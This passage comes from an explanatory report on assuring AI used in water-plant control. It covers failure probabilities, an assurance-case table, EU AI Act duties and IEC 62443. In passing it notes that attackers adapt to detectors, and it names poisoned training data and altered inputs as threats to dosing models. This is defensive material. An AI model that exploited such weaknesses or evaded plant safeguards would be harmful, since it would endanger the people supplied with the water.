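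If the dosing controls went dangerously wrong once in ten years and the safety system failed one time in 100, an accident would occur about once in 1,000 years. Adding an AI alarm that failed one time in ten would reduce this to about once in 10,000 years, but only if the alarm and the safety system failed independently. If both relied on the same chlorine sensor, the alarm would add no protection when that sensor failed.

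It is also difficult to show that an AI detector meets even the lowest grade. If a detector found all 36 attacks in the SWaT recording, its true miss rate could still be as high as 8%, assuming the attacks were a random sample. That would be barely enough for SIL 1, and an attacker would choose the cases that the detector misses. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. For now, it makes more sense to use AI as an extra source of warnings than to replace a float switch with it.

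### Assurance cases

Engineers can combine such arguments in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and environment. The table shows part of a possible assurance case for the camera and dosing models at the water plant.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong AI command can't move the dose outside 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L | Tests of the PLC's limits with extreme commands | An attacker reprograms the PLC |
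| Every dose in that range is safe | Laboratory results from floods and droughts | A new pollutant enters the river |
| Staff will notice if the model drifts | Daily water samples, and drills with false camera images | Staff skip samples because the model is usually right |
| The plant can run without the model | Regular drills with the model switched off | Experienced operators leave |

The last column shows staff when to review a claim and which claims depend on the model. If the first two claims are sound, the plant needs much less evidence about the model's accuracy.

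An assurance case can also create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer who looks for reasons to reject the case could reduce this risk. For AI, the reviewer should also consider attackers who adapt to the model, since evidence about random faults doesn't cover them.

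### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union will require much of this evidence by law for some systems. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk.

Providers of high-risk systems must:

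- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable training and test data
- keep technical documentation and enable automatic logging
- give clear instructions and design the system for human oversight
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including against poisoned data and altered inputs.

Operators who use the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents.

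These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

The Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components, so the malware detector on the water plant's engineering workstation would not be one. The preamble lists water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, so an anomaly detector that looks for both attacks and dangerous pressure could be high-risk, even if its vendor sells it as a security product. Systems already in use when the duties take effect are also largely exempt unless their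 design changes significantly. Because plants replace OT so slowly, many may run exempt systems well into the 2030s.

The United States has no equivalent law for AI in critical infrastructure. Federal guidance issued after 29 September 2026, the date of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, may use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

### Are existing security standards enough?

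Some engineers argue that plants need to follow existing standards before anyone writes new ones for AI. IEC 62443, the international industrial security series, already covers access control, network separation and secure updates. The Polish and Mexican cases support this view. The attackers in Poland relied heavily on default passwords and poorly separated networks, and a password stopped the attempt in Mexico. According to CERT Polska, following the manufacturer's installation advice would have disabled the account that the attackers used to damage the protection relays. New rules also take time and money that a small utility might better spend on changing its passwords.

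The argument for separate requirements applies to AI that the plant itself uses. Ordinary security controls can keep an attacker away from a model, but they can't show whether the model still works after river conditions change or whether its training data included data from an old attack. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. NIST's plan for a critical infrastructure profile also suggests that its general AI framework isn't specific enough.

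How many extra requirements a plant needs depends on what the AI does. For a malware detector on the engineering workstation, existing standards cover most of the risk if the plant also tests updates and keeps a way to work without the detector. For a model that sets the chlorine dose, the plant also needs rules for retraining, evidence of accuracy in unusual conditions and hard limits on the model's commands. Functional safety standards provide the method for setting those limits, but they are much less help in judging a model that changes with each retraining.
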